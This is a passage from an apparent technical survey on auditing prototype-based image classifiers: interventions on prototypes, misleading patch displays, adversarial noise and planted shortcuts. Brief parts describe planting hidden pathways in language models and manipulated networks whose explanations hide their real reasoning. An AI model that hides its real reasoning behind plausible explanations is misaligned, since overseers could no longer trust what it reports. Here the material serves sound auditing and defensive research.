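If replacing a prototype with a random vector does change the decisions, the result is less informative. The numbers in a ProtoPNet latent patch all lie between 0 and 1, so a random vector with negative entries may resemble no part of any bird. Its similarity scores would then be low everywhere, much as if the auditor had deleted the prototype. The result shows that the network depends on having something better than noise in that position, but a prototype of another sparrow's head might have worked as well.

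An auditor can take more realistic replacements from the training images. One option is a latent patch picked at random, which is how Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) create extra candidate prototypes in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. Replacing a sparrow's head with a random patch tests whether any piece of a bird would work as well, while using another sparrow's head, matched for typicality, tests whether the original sparrow matters. If the random patch changes many decisions and the matched head changes almost none, the network depends on having a sparrow's head but not on the particular case it displays.

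### Activity that the network never normally has

Interventions can also make a network behave in ways that it never does with real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose that all natural activity for a class lies within a circle of radius 1, and a researcher combines the horizontal position of the point (1, 0) with the vertical position of the point (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle.

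Altering a vector can produce one unlike any that natural inputs produce. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, where inputs from class A activate the first or second unit and never the third. They took two inputs from class B and added the average difference between the classes. Both answers changed to A, as intended, but for one of the inputs the change came entirely from the third unit, which no natural input had activated.

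In ProtoPNet, only a weighted sum follows the similarity scores, so changing a score can't activate a later hidden unit. The risk of activating one is greater when the auditor alters latent patches or earlier layers, or when the prototypes are in the middle of a network.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that measuring how far altered activity lies from normal activity can fail to identify interventions that work through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which interventions had worked this way. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a right-mechanism one only 21% to 46% of the time, which is worse than chance.

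Their alternative restricts each unit downstream of the intervention to the range of activity seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. When the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal ranges, this measure ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82% to 100% of the time. It was much less reliable when each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination of activity across units was unusual.

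These failures may be uncommon in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their normal ranges. But on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions did, using a method that had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

### Interventions in a language model

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a language model of the same name, with 32 prototypes in each layer. The prototypes are trained vectors rather than stored cases, so the paper's experiments can't test case-based explanations, but they do show how to use controls. Each prototype has a channel that passes information along a sentence. A write gate controls what enters the channel, and a read gate controls what later words receive from it.

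Yordanov and colleagues found one prototype that responded to words such as "women" and "girls", another that responded to words such as "man" and "boy", and a control with no clear gender preference. They replaced each vector with random numbers or shut one of its gates, then measured the probability of the next word. The table gives the relative change in the probability of "women" in a sentence about inequality in sport.

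| Prototype | Random vector | Write gate shut | Read gate shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | −17.8% | −16.6% | +7.6% |
| Male | +11.5% | +17.0% | +12.7% |
| Control | +0.7% | +2.3% | −0.6% |

The small changes for the control suggest that disturbing an arbitrary prototype would not have had the same effect. But the changes are relative to a starting probability of only 3.21%, so shutting the female prototype's write gate lowered the probability to about 2.68%. Shutting the same prototype's read gate raised the probability, so an auditor should report exactly which part they disabled.

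The sentence was also a favourable choice because it came from the text that most strongly activated the female prototype. Yordanov and colleagues tested "women" in four other sentences where it had a starting probability of at least 1%. Shutting the write gate changed its probability by between −2.3% and +3.5%, averaging about +0.2%. This is weak evidence that the model generally needs the prototype to predict "women".

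The results for other topics were mixed. Replacing a prototype associated with New Zealand lowered the probability of "Zealand" in all four test sentences, by 1.1% to 20.7%. For COVID, all three training runs produced a prototype that responded to the topic, but in one run, shutting the prototype's write gate changed the probability of "COVID" by between −22% and +27%. A prototype that responds to a topic therefore doesn't necessarily make words about that topic more likely.

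A single control prototype also provides only a weak comparison. An auditor could repeat the intervention on the other 31 prototypes in the layer to see whether the chosen one has an unusually large effect.

### Removal followed by refitting

Developers who remove a prototype often refit the final layer to recover lost accuracy. Testing the network before refitting shows whether it uses the prototype, while testing it after refitting shows whether a similar network could perform well without it.

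Donnelly and colleagues study Rashomon sets, where a Rashomon set is all the models of a given kind whose error stays below a chosen limit. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps a ProtoPNet's feature extractor and prototype vectors fixed and looks for all the final-layer weights that work nearly as well as the best ones. The error is roughly bowl-shaped near the best weights, so the acceptable weights fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension per weight. To remove a prototype, the method keeps only the part of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If there is no such part, every acceptable network uses the prototype.

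The two sparrow heads show how equally accurate networks can respond differently when a prototype is removed. Suppose their vectors are identical and both have a weight of 1. Changing the weights to 2 and 0 leaves every output the same, but now the first head contributes 3.0 to the lead and the second contributes nothing. Removing the first reverses the decision, and removing the second has no effect. As with the prototypes that moved along a class boundary, the developer can't tell from the outputs which version they have.

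Donnelly and colleagues saw a similar shift in a trained network. When they removed prototype 414 with Proto-RSet, the weight of prototype 415 roughly doubled, although the two prototypes were fairly different.

In another experiment, they added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species so that a network could identify it by its square. They then asked 31 people to remove the prototypes that focused on the squares, and participants removed 81 on average. Setting those prototypes' weights to zero lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, but after refitting the drop was only 0.6 points. An auditor who saw only the refitted network might wrongly conclude that the original had barely used the squares.

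Refitting can undo the removal. One common method penalizes the weights of removed prototypes but does not force them to stay at zero, and Donnelly and colleagues found that these prototypes often regained some weight. The auditor should therefore check the weights after refitting.

Removing a prototype that looks wrong can make a classifier much less accurate. Donnelly and colleagues identified ten of the 21 prototypes in a skin-lesion classifier that either duplicated others or didn't focus on the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet indicated that the tenth was essential, and accuracy fell to 57.9% when they removed it anyway. A prototype that the classifier needs for accuracy may still be a medically poor reason for a diagnosis.

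### Choosing interventions that separate explanations

An auditor needs a way to choose among the many possible interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. The method finds an intervention for which the candidates make different predictions, performs it on the real system and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It repeats this until no intervention below a cost limit can separate the remaining candidates.

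For the sparrow decision, there could be five candidates, all of which predict "sparrow" when nothing changes:

| Candidate | Remove head 1 | Remove head 2 | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only head 1 matters | Finch | Sparrow | Finch |
| Only head 2 matters | Sparrow | Finch | Finch |
| The label needs both heads | Finch | Finch | Finch |
| Either head is enough | Sparrow | Sparrow | Finch |
| Neither head matters | Sparrow | Sparrow | Sparrow |

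Removing each head separately leaves the label at "sparrow", which rules out the first three candidates. If the limit is one removal per test, the method stops there. The last two candidates give the same label after any one removal, so the method can guarantee that label but not the explanation for it. Raising the limit to two lets the auditor remove both heads together, which leaves only "either head is enough".

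If the true model is among the candidates, every remaining candidate will correctly predict the outcomes of all allowed interventions within the limit. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on images of three coloured digits, in which a digit's ink colour always corresponded to its size. Their networks made no errors on new images of this kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time. Certifying what a network perceived took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

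The guarantee fails if no candidate is right. In some networks, the decision bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and the certificates covering that unit could be wrong without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these cases. For a part-prototype network, the candidates should therefore include one in which the decision depends on the background or on prototypes missing from the explanation. The auditor should also run some random tests at the end.

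### What the source image taught the feature extractor

Deleting a prototype vector removes one stored patch, but the photograph it came from also helped train the feature extractor, the layers that turn images into latent patches. The network may have learned from that photograph to detect a streaked crown, and it will still do so after the vector is deleted. The effects of a stored vector and a training example therefore need separate tests.

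To test the training example, the auditor can remove the photograph from the training set and train the network again. Combining this with changes to the prototype separates the two roles:

| | Its patch serves as a prototype | Its patch does not |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph in the training set | The original network | Replace the vector with a matched patch |
| Photograph not in the training set | Train without it, then add its patch as a prototype | Train without it |

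The auditor compares the four versions on new photographs that resemble the source. If the lead is larger whenever the patch serves as a prototype, the stored vector has an effect of its own. If the lead depends only on whether the source photograph was in the training set, the displayed case influences the lead through the feature extractor, an effect that the explanation doesn't describe.

Each version needs several training runs, as in the transfer tests that swap training images. The auditor should also train some networks with a matched photograph removed, one that supplied no prototype, to see how much losing any single example matters. Redundancy can hide an effect here too, since the network may learn almost the same thing from another photograph of the same bird.

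Influence estimates avoid the cost of retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted a method called influence functions to neural networks in 2017. It approximates how an output $f(x)$, such as the lead on a new photograph, would change without training image $i$:

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images and $L_i$ is the error on image $i$. The gradients show how the output and the error respond to small changes in the network's weights. The matrix $H$ describes how the average training error curves as the weights change.

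The category with lengths 1, 2, 3 and 10 can be used to test the formula. A model that stores only the average has one weight, which is 4. If its error on each item is half the squared distance from the average, $H$ is 1. The formula then predicts that removing the item of length 10 will change the average by (4 − 10)/4 = −1.5. The real change is −2, because the average of the other three lengths is 2. The estimate is closer when there are more items and each one affects the average less.

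Influence is harder to estimate in deep networks because their error has many local minima, and retraining may lead to a different one. In 2020, Samyadeep Basu, Philip Pope and Soheil Feizi reported that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. An auditor should therefore check some of the estimates by retraining.

The estimates are more reliable for a final layer on top of a fixed feature extractor, because its error has only one minimum. However, a calculation restricted to the final layer omits any effect the source image had on the feature extractor during training.

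## Testing whether the displayed patch explains the similarity score

A prototype vector can control a network's decisions while the picture shown for it misleads the user. Removing or altering the vector tests only whether the network uses it. The user sees only a patch of a training photograph, such as a streaked brown head, and has to guess what the network matched.

That guess assumes that the network responded to the head and not to something near it, and that it matched a property the user would notice, such as the streaks. These assumptions need separate tests because a patch can be in the right place and still lead the user to infer the wrong property.

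### Does the patch mark the right place?

To display a patch, ProtoPNet stretches its small grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph, even though each cell may draw on a much wider area. ProtoTree does the same but first sets every cell except the highest to zero.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues tested whether the displayed patches contain the pixels that matter to the similarity score (*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, 2023). They compared the default display with two methods that trace a score back through the network's layers to individual pixels. SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averaged over several noisy copies of the image. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) divides the score among the pixels layer by layer.

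They blacked out the pixels that a method ranked as most important, in steps of 0.1% of the image up to 2%, and recorded how much of the similarity score remained. If the method is good, removing these pixels makes the score drop sharply. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version of the paper, added a random ranking as a baseline. The table gives the average share of the score that remained when they tested each prototype on the bird photograph it came from.

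| Method | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Default display | 39% | 98% |
| SmoothGrads | 37% | 91% |
| PRP | 31% | 78% |
| Random pixels | 77% | 99% |

ProtoTree's default display is barely better than choosing pixels at random. ProtoPNet's default display is much better than random and only slightly worse than PRP. ProtoPNet probably does better because its photographs were cropped to the bird, which leaves less background to mark by mistake.

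A misplaced patch can make a sound network look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. By this measure, the default display made 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs look like background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%, leaving only one prototype that looked like background. An auditor who trusted the default display might have rejected the network for relying on the background to recognize birds.

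But under the 5% threshold, a patch that is 90% leaves still counts as showing the bird, so the low figure for PRP doesn't prove that the background has no influence. A ProtoPNet built on different convolutional layers (VGG-19) still had 10.0% background prototypes under PRP, compared with 15.4% under the default display. The default display can also hide a real bias. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work by Srishti Gautam and others in which ProtoPNet's pictures sometimes didn't show that the network was relying on an irrelevant mark in the image.

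In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) ran the opposite test, leaving the marked area alone and changing the rest of the photograph. For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew the smallest rectangle containing the highest-scoring 10% of pixels. They then searched for the changes outside the rectangle that would lower the score most, within a fixed limit. If the score depended only on the marked area, these changes would not affect it.

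| Network | Fall in score | Accuracy before and after the edit | Fall in score with corrected training | Accuracy before and after, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8%, 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5%, 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9%, 78.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6%, 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6%, 81.5% |

ProtoTree lost 12 points of accuracy even though the similarity score under attack fell by only 6.5%. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the attack's effect on other prototypes, since a rectangle around the head leaves the wings open to attack. The fall in the similarity score is therefore the better measure of whether a particular patch is misplaced.

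To correct the problem, Sacha and colleagues changed the training. The network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the marked area hidden, and a penalty discourages differences between the two grids of scores. They also hid or disturbed random rectangles in half of the training images. On birds, the random rectangles alone cut ProtoPNet's fall from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%. On cars, the rectangles alone made no difference, but combining them with the penalty cut the fall from 28.4% to 1.3%. The second pass lengthens training by about 40%, and the method hardly helps ProtoPool. Because the method produces a different network, it can't repair the explanations of one already in use.

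These figures describe the worst changes that a search could find, and ordinary changes of background may do much less. In a gentler test, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) add random noise outside the marked area and measure how much the score, the best-matching location and the picture itself change. An auditor could run both tests, using the search to find how badly a patch can mislead and the noise to get a better estimate of how much it usually does.

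### When people and the network disagree about similarity

Even a correctly placed patch explains a similarity score only if the network's measure of similarity matches the user's. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people, and whether patches that look the same to people get similar scores.

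For the first question, they started with correctly classified photographs in which a stored head matched the bird's head. They searched for a pattern of noise that would lower the score at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. They let each colour value change by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to see. With the noise added, the network matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, sometimes with a higher score than the real head had received, and still gave the right label.

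They tested this on 200 photographs, trying the five highest-scoring prototypes in each. The noise moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs for one network and 93.0% for another. The success rate for any single prototype could be lower.

Such noise has to be designed, and designed noise can fool most neural networks. The experiment therefore shows that someone can make the explanation disagree with what people see, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary photographs.

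The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression, a common way of shrinking image files, to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species. People can barely see the difference, but a network can learn that traces of compression indicate certain species. One ProtoPNet identified 80.2% of test photographs correctly when those of the same 100 species were compressed, and 44.8% when none were. About half of the test photographs differed between the two tests, so accuracy on that half must have fallen by roughly 71 percentage points.

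The displayed patches showed parts of birds, so a user would have had no reason to suspect that compression was raising the scores. Removing the compression changed which prototypes scored highest, rather than lowering all the scores evenly. A similar problem could arise in medicine if most images of one disease came from a particular scanner.

Both problems have partial remedies. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training images from every species, the same type of network reached 76.3% accuracy with no test photographs compressed and 74.7% with those from the original 100 species compressed. The scores became steadier but still varied. Training on deliberately disturbed images cut the success rate of the designed noise to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8%. The compression problem is therefore fairly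 easy to fix, but only if the developer knows to look for it.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared human and model judgments in a study of four explanation methods with nearly 1,000 participants. People rated how similar each ProtoPNet prototype was to the image region the network had matched with it. Their ratings had no significant correlation with the network's scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between human and model judgments was only 0.06.

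Participants still found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions with their explanations and picked the correct one about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The study also covered two methods that highlight regions of an image, so these results aren't specific to prototypes.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the study's design because people are unreliable at rating a vague quality on a fine scale, and because the questionnaire, unlike the networks themselves, hid the scores and grouped the prototypes by class. The first objection matters most here, because noisy ratings would weaken the correlation even if people and the network largely agreed. A correlation near zero shows that the pictures didn't help these participants anticipate the scores, but it may exaggerate the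 disagreement. It would be easier for participants, and a fairer test, to ask which of two pairs looks more alike.

### A bird classifier with pictures of cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) built a bird classifier that explains its decisions by displaying patches from car photographs. They trained ProtoViT on the usual bird photographs, using three different transformers, then replaced its prototypes with the car patches and adjusted the final layer. In one explanation, the strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet was the similarity between its eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

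They also replaced the prototypes with pieces of photographs of 13 bird species that the classifier had not been trained to recognize. The table gives the accuracy with each set of prototypes.

| Transformer | Original birds | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny (the smallest) | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

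For each prototype, Baniecki and Biecek searched the car photographs for the piece whose latent representation was most similar to the stored one. This changed the picture completely but changed the vector as little as the available cars allowed, so the result does not show that the prototypes do nothing.

A small change in a vector can have only a small effect on its scores. ProtoViT compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. If $p$ is the original vector, $q$ is its replacement and $z$ is any latent patch, all scaled to length 1, then

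$$|z \cdot p - z \cdot q| \le \|p - q\|$$

If the vector from the car lies 0.1 from the vector it replaces, no latent patch's similarity can change by more than 0.1, however different the two pictures look. A classifier could therefore depend heavily on its prototype vectors and still make nearly the same predictions after the swap.

A cruder version of the experiment supports this reading. Baniecki and Biecek assigned the car photographs to bird species at random, so that each prototype could move only to a piece of a car assigned to its own species. With fewer cars to choose from, each prototype would usually have had to move further. Accuracy was only 74.5% with CaiT-XXS-24 and 68.6% with DeiT-Tiny. If the classifier ignored its prototype vectors, the choice of cars shouldn't have affected accuracy.

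Refitting the final layer makes the result harder to interpret. A photograph's similarities to 2,000 varied reference points contain a lot of information about it, even if the points are strange, and the new weights can use that information. Some of the accuracy in the table may therefore come from refitting, so an auditor should also measure accuracy before refitting, as when removing prototypes.

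The experiment shows that a picture alone can't tell a user what the network responds to, because almost the same vector can come from a bird's wing or a car door. In some cases the shared property seems to be colour, since one prototype links black wings with black car doors and another links orange birds with orange cars. Baniecki and Biecek warn that even these interpretations may come from people's habit of finding the likeness they expect.

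They conclude that prototype-based networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The car experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because a better description of a prototype might explain the similarity score even when a single picture doesn't. They also report that a deliberately manipulated network can produce plausible explanations that hide the real reason for its prediction.

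### Remedies for unclear prototypes

Defenders of these networks can reply that a normally trained network would never display a car. ProtoPNet's projection uses only training images of the prototype's own class, so the picture at least shows the right species. An auditor can confirm this by checking the label of each source photograph.

A displayed patch can mislead people about which features raise the similarity score. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from a normally trained ProtoPNet. One prototype showed red webbed feet, which a person might take to represent webbed feet, but the network responded mostly to the colour and gave high scores to birds of another species whose red feet weren't webbed. Another prototype showed a red eye but also matched black-eyed birds, because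 the network was responding to light and dark stripes around the eye.

Nauta and colleagues discovered this by changing a photograph's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, one at a time, and recording how much the prototype's score fell at the same location. To make the five changes comparable, they adjusted the strength of each until all five moved the latent patches by the same average distance.

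For an overall description of a prototype, they averaged the falls over all the training photographs, giving more weight to photographs in which the prototype scored highly. If $g_k$ is the original score for photograph $k$ and $\hat{g}_k$ is the score after the change, the importance of the attribute is

$$\frac{\sum_k g_k\,(g_k - \hat{g}_k)}{\sum_k g_k}$$

Suppose a colour change lowers the similarity score from 4 to 3 on a photograph that shows the red feet, but leaves it at 0.5 on a photograph that doesn't. A plain average gives an importance of 0.5. The weighted average gives 0.89 because it puts less weight on the second photograph, which provides little information about the prototype.

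This method can distinguish prototypes that look alike. Four prototypes for the white pelican looked very similar, but for one test photograph, one depended mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. However, the method's five attributes overlap, because smoothing away texture can also blur shape, and they can't include every property a network might use. Nauta and colleagues say that the importance scores did not differ significantly between training and test photographs, but they report tiny p-values, which would normally indicate a difference. An auditor should repeat that comparison before relying on the scores for new photographs.

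Another remedy is to show several pictures for each prototype. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces each prototype vector with a ball around a central point in latent space. Every latent patch inside the ball gets the same score, so any training patch that falls inside it is an equally valid picture of the prototype. If the pictures show blue wings, blue heads and blue tails, the user can infer that the prototype represents the colour blue, but if they all show blue wings, the user still can't tell whether colour or shape matters.

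The change had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure whether people understand the prototypes better. The car experiment suggests that showing several pictures helps only partly. When Baniecki and Biecek displayed several of the bird patches closest to each car prototype, shared colours and shapes became easier to see, but viewers couldn't confirm from the display that the network was using them.

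A more thorough solution is to build named attributes into the network. Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models, which first predict labelled properties and then use only those predictions to choose a class. These models have no pictures to swap, and a user who reads "red feet" doesn't have to guess between colour and shape. The original version needs training images labelled for every property, although later versions generate the list of properties automatically. Baniecki and Biecek also mention a 2025 design by Pach and colleagues that keeps the prototypes but separates colour from other visual features, and they credit it with making the networks easier to interpret. They say that researchers had not yet tested whether someone could plant hidden behaviour in a concept bottleneck model.

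### Checks for an audit

For a trained network, the auditor can first check the patch's location by blurring the area inside the displayed patch, then restoring it and blurring an equal area outside, and comparing how much the score falls each time. Blurring alters the image less than blacking out pixels, which creates images unlike any in training. The auditor should record both the score at the latent patch that originally matched and the highest score across all latent patches, because a new match elsewhere can keep the highest score up after the original match is lost.

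| Edits that lower the score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Only those inside the patch | The patch marks the right place |
| Only those outside it | The display is misplaced |
| Both | The network uses a wider area than the patch shows |
| Neither | The edits are too weak, or the property survives blurring |

The result in the last row is common for colour, which blurring barely affects. Repeating the edits on the photograph that supplied the prototype is also useful, because the display can be accurate for one image but not the other.

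The auditor should next alter photographs one attribute at a time, as Nauta and colleagues did. The alterations should include changes that people hardly notice, such as compression and slight shifts in brightness, because the displayed patch can't show whether these affect the score. The results suggest a description, such as "responds to red feet, webbed or not", that the auditor can test on new photographs. Those with red unwebbed feet should score highly, and those with grey webbed feet should not. If the description fails this test, the altered photographs may have misled the auditor about what the network uses.

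Finally, the auditor can ask people to predict the scores. Each participant sees the displayed patch and two new photographs, and chooses the photograph they expect to score higher for that prototype. Participants don't need a fine rating scale, and the network's scores determine which answer is right. Guessing gives 50% correct answers on average, and usually between 43% and 57% over 200 independent choices.

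People might score above that range just by choosing whichever photograph looks more like the right species. To check for this, a second group should do the same task with the real patch replaced by a different one from the same species. If both groups predict equally well, the displayed patch gave people no information about its prototype beyond the species. Using two photographs of the same species would also keep people from relying on species, but it would make the task harder.

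## Trying the whole audit on classifiers with known mechanisms

Nobody can look up how a trained network decides, so an auditor has no right answer to check the audit's conclusion against. The audit therefore needs to be tried on classifiers whose mechanisms the auditor already knows. If it identifies one of those mechanisms incorrectly, its conclusion about a real network deserves little trust.

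In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system with a known mechanism. They simulated a chip that ran early video games such as Donkey Kong and that engineers understand at the level of individual transistors. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked which of three games would still start. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, and disabling 1,560 stopped every game. Disabling any of a few hundred others stopped some games but not all, so a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. In fact, the transistors carry out small operations such as addition, and none is specific to a game. Similarly, if removing a prototype disrupts only a classifier's sparrow decisions, an auditor might conclude that the prototype represents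 sparrows when it actually responds to brown.

### Three classifiers worked through by hand

This constructed example is small enough to check with a calculator. It applies three classifiers to the four-digit cards of the 5-4 categories:

- E stores all nine training cards and applies the exemplar model, with a factor of 0.3 for each mismatched digit.
- P stores only 1111 for category A and 0000 for category B, and compares each card with both, using the same factor of 0.3.
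- L counts the 1s on a card. Its log-odds for A, meaning $\ln[P(A)/P(B)]$, are 2.41 times the number of 1s minus 2. It also calculates the card's similarity to 1111 and 0000 and displays the closer one as its reason, but the decision ignores these similarities.

P and L give the same answer for every card. A card with $k$ 1s differs from 1111 in $4-k$ digits and from 0000 in $k$ digits, so P's log-odds are

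$$\ln\frac{0.3^{\,4-k}}{0.3^{\,k}} = (4-2k)\ln 0.3 \approx 2.41\,(k-2)$$

which is L's rule, apart from rounding. This is a small case of the earlier proof that a classifier with one prototype per class can also be a linear one. The table shows what an auditor would find by running the tests in order.

| Test | E | P | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, trained cards 1110 and 1010 | 0.71, 0.85 | 0.92, 0.50 | 0.92, 0.50 |
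| Transfer, new cards 1000 and 0100 | 0.45, 0.24 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| Gradient, average for cards with 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 ones | 0.86, 0.78, 0.56, 0.33, 0.12 | 0.99, 0.92, 0.50, 0.08, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.92, 0.50, 0.08, 0.01 |
| Average error of the prototype formula | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total similarity calculated inside for 1111 and 1110 | 1.51, 2.21 | 1.01, 0.33 | 1.01, 0.33 |
| Change the stored 1111 to 1101, answer for 1110 | No stored 1111 | 0.92 to 0.77 | 0.92 to 0.92 |
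| Delete the stored 1011, answer for 1010 | 0.85 to 0.82 | No stored 1011 | No stored 1011 |

The transfer test separates E from P and L. The new cards give cleaner evidence because no classifier has stored them. Cards 1000 and 0100 each have a single 1, so P and L treat them alike. E gives A nearly twice the probability for 1000, which is one digit away from the stored A card 1010, as for 0100.

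The gradient falls as the number of 1s decreases in all three classifiers. E's gradient is flatter, but response scaling could easily remove that difference. With $\gamma = 3$, E's output for 1111 would rise from 0.86 to above 0.99.

Model fitting also identifies E but leaves P and L tied. A penalty for complexity can't break the tie, because each formula has one adjustable number and the two numbers are interchangeable. Internal recordings don't break it either, because L calculates the same similarities as P for its display.

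Changing the stored 1111 to 1101 distinguishes P from L. P's answer for 1110 drops to 0.77, while L shows a different picture but gives the same answer as before. The auditor can also predict that P's answer will fall for the eight cards whose third digit is 1 and rise for the other eight. Arbitrary damage to the classifier would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Deleting 1011 from E lowers its answer for 1010 only slightly, because 1010 still matches its own stored copy. The new card 0011 is a better choice for this test, because the deletion lowers E's answer for it from 0.60 to 0.48, which changes the label.

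### How many observations the verdict needs

The auditor could never distinguish P from L by their answers alone, however many cards it showed them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose a procedure asserts a claim about a mechanism at most 5% of the time when the claim is false. If a mechanism that makes the claim false would produce identical data, the procedure can also assert the claim at most 5% of the time when it is true.

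When the data do differ, their theorem sets a minimum average number of trials, $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$. Here $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of false assertions and $D$ is the information that each trial provides against the closest rival. For a yes-or-no answer, with probability $p$ under the true mechanism and $q$ under the rival,

$$D = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose the auditor has changed 1111 to 1101 and sees only labels drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities. With card 1110, $p$ is 0.77 for P and $q$ is 0.92 for L, so $D$ is 0.102 and the auditor needs about 29 answers on average. With card 1010, P's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.23, and the auditor needs only about 20 answers. An auditor who can read the exact probabilities needs only one card, but still has to sample images if the claim is about photographs in general.

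Real networks may also fall between P and L. Suppose a fourth classifier averages their log-odds. After the change to 1101, its answer for 1110 falls from 0.92 to 0.86. In log-odds, that is half of P's fall, which correctly indicates that half of the decision passes through the prototype. An auditor should therefore report the size of the effect, not just whether there was one.

### Planting mechanisms in image networks

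The hand-worked example has no noise, and its features are known. To find out how often the audit errs on photographs, the auditor has to build image classifiers with known mechanisms and audit those:

1. Train a feature extractor and freeze it. Build an exemplar classifier on top of it that sums similarity to stored training images, and a prototype classifier that compares images with class averages.
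2. Use the linear-classifier proof to calculate an output layer that copies the prototype classifier exactly. Attach the class averages to it for display only.
3. Build harder cases too, such as classifiers with duplicate prototypes, a mixture of two mechanisms, or a prototype that responds to the background.
4. Repeat all of this with newly trained feature extractors.
5. Confirm that each classifier uses the mechanism it is supposed to have.
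6. Set the audit's thresholds on some of the classifiers. Then have someone who doesn't know which is which audit the rest, and count the wrong verdicts.

The repetition matters because networks with the same accuracy can work differently. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks on the same task, and all reached 100% accuracy. By their measure, ten of the networks needed two hidden units to carry the relevant information, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

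Classifiers built this way have known mechanisms only in their last steps, but it is also possible to give a whole network a known mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes compiling a simple program into a network's weights, or training an ordinary network to follow a predetermined explanation. Compiled networks may be unusually tidy, which could make an audit look better than it is. The transformers in *InterpBench* (2024) avoid some of this problem because their weights and activations resemble those of naturally trained networks, even though their mechanisms are known.

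A developer can also plant a shortcut by adding a mark to the training images of one class, but the network may not learn to use the mark, so someone has to check. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the mark to images that the network assigned to other classes and measured how often its answer switched to the marked class. They counted a network as relying on the mark if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the rate stayed below 10% for every class and every mark they tested. They put networks in between in neither group, which kept ambiguous cases out of the error rates.

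### A planted shortcut in ProtoPNet

In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) planted a shortcut in a ProtoPNet, a part-prototype network, by training it on five kinds of traffic sign with a yellow square pasted onto every stop sign. The network then recognized all the test stop signs with the square but only 6.5% of those without it, so it had clearly learned to rely on the square.

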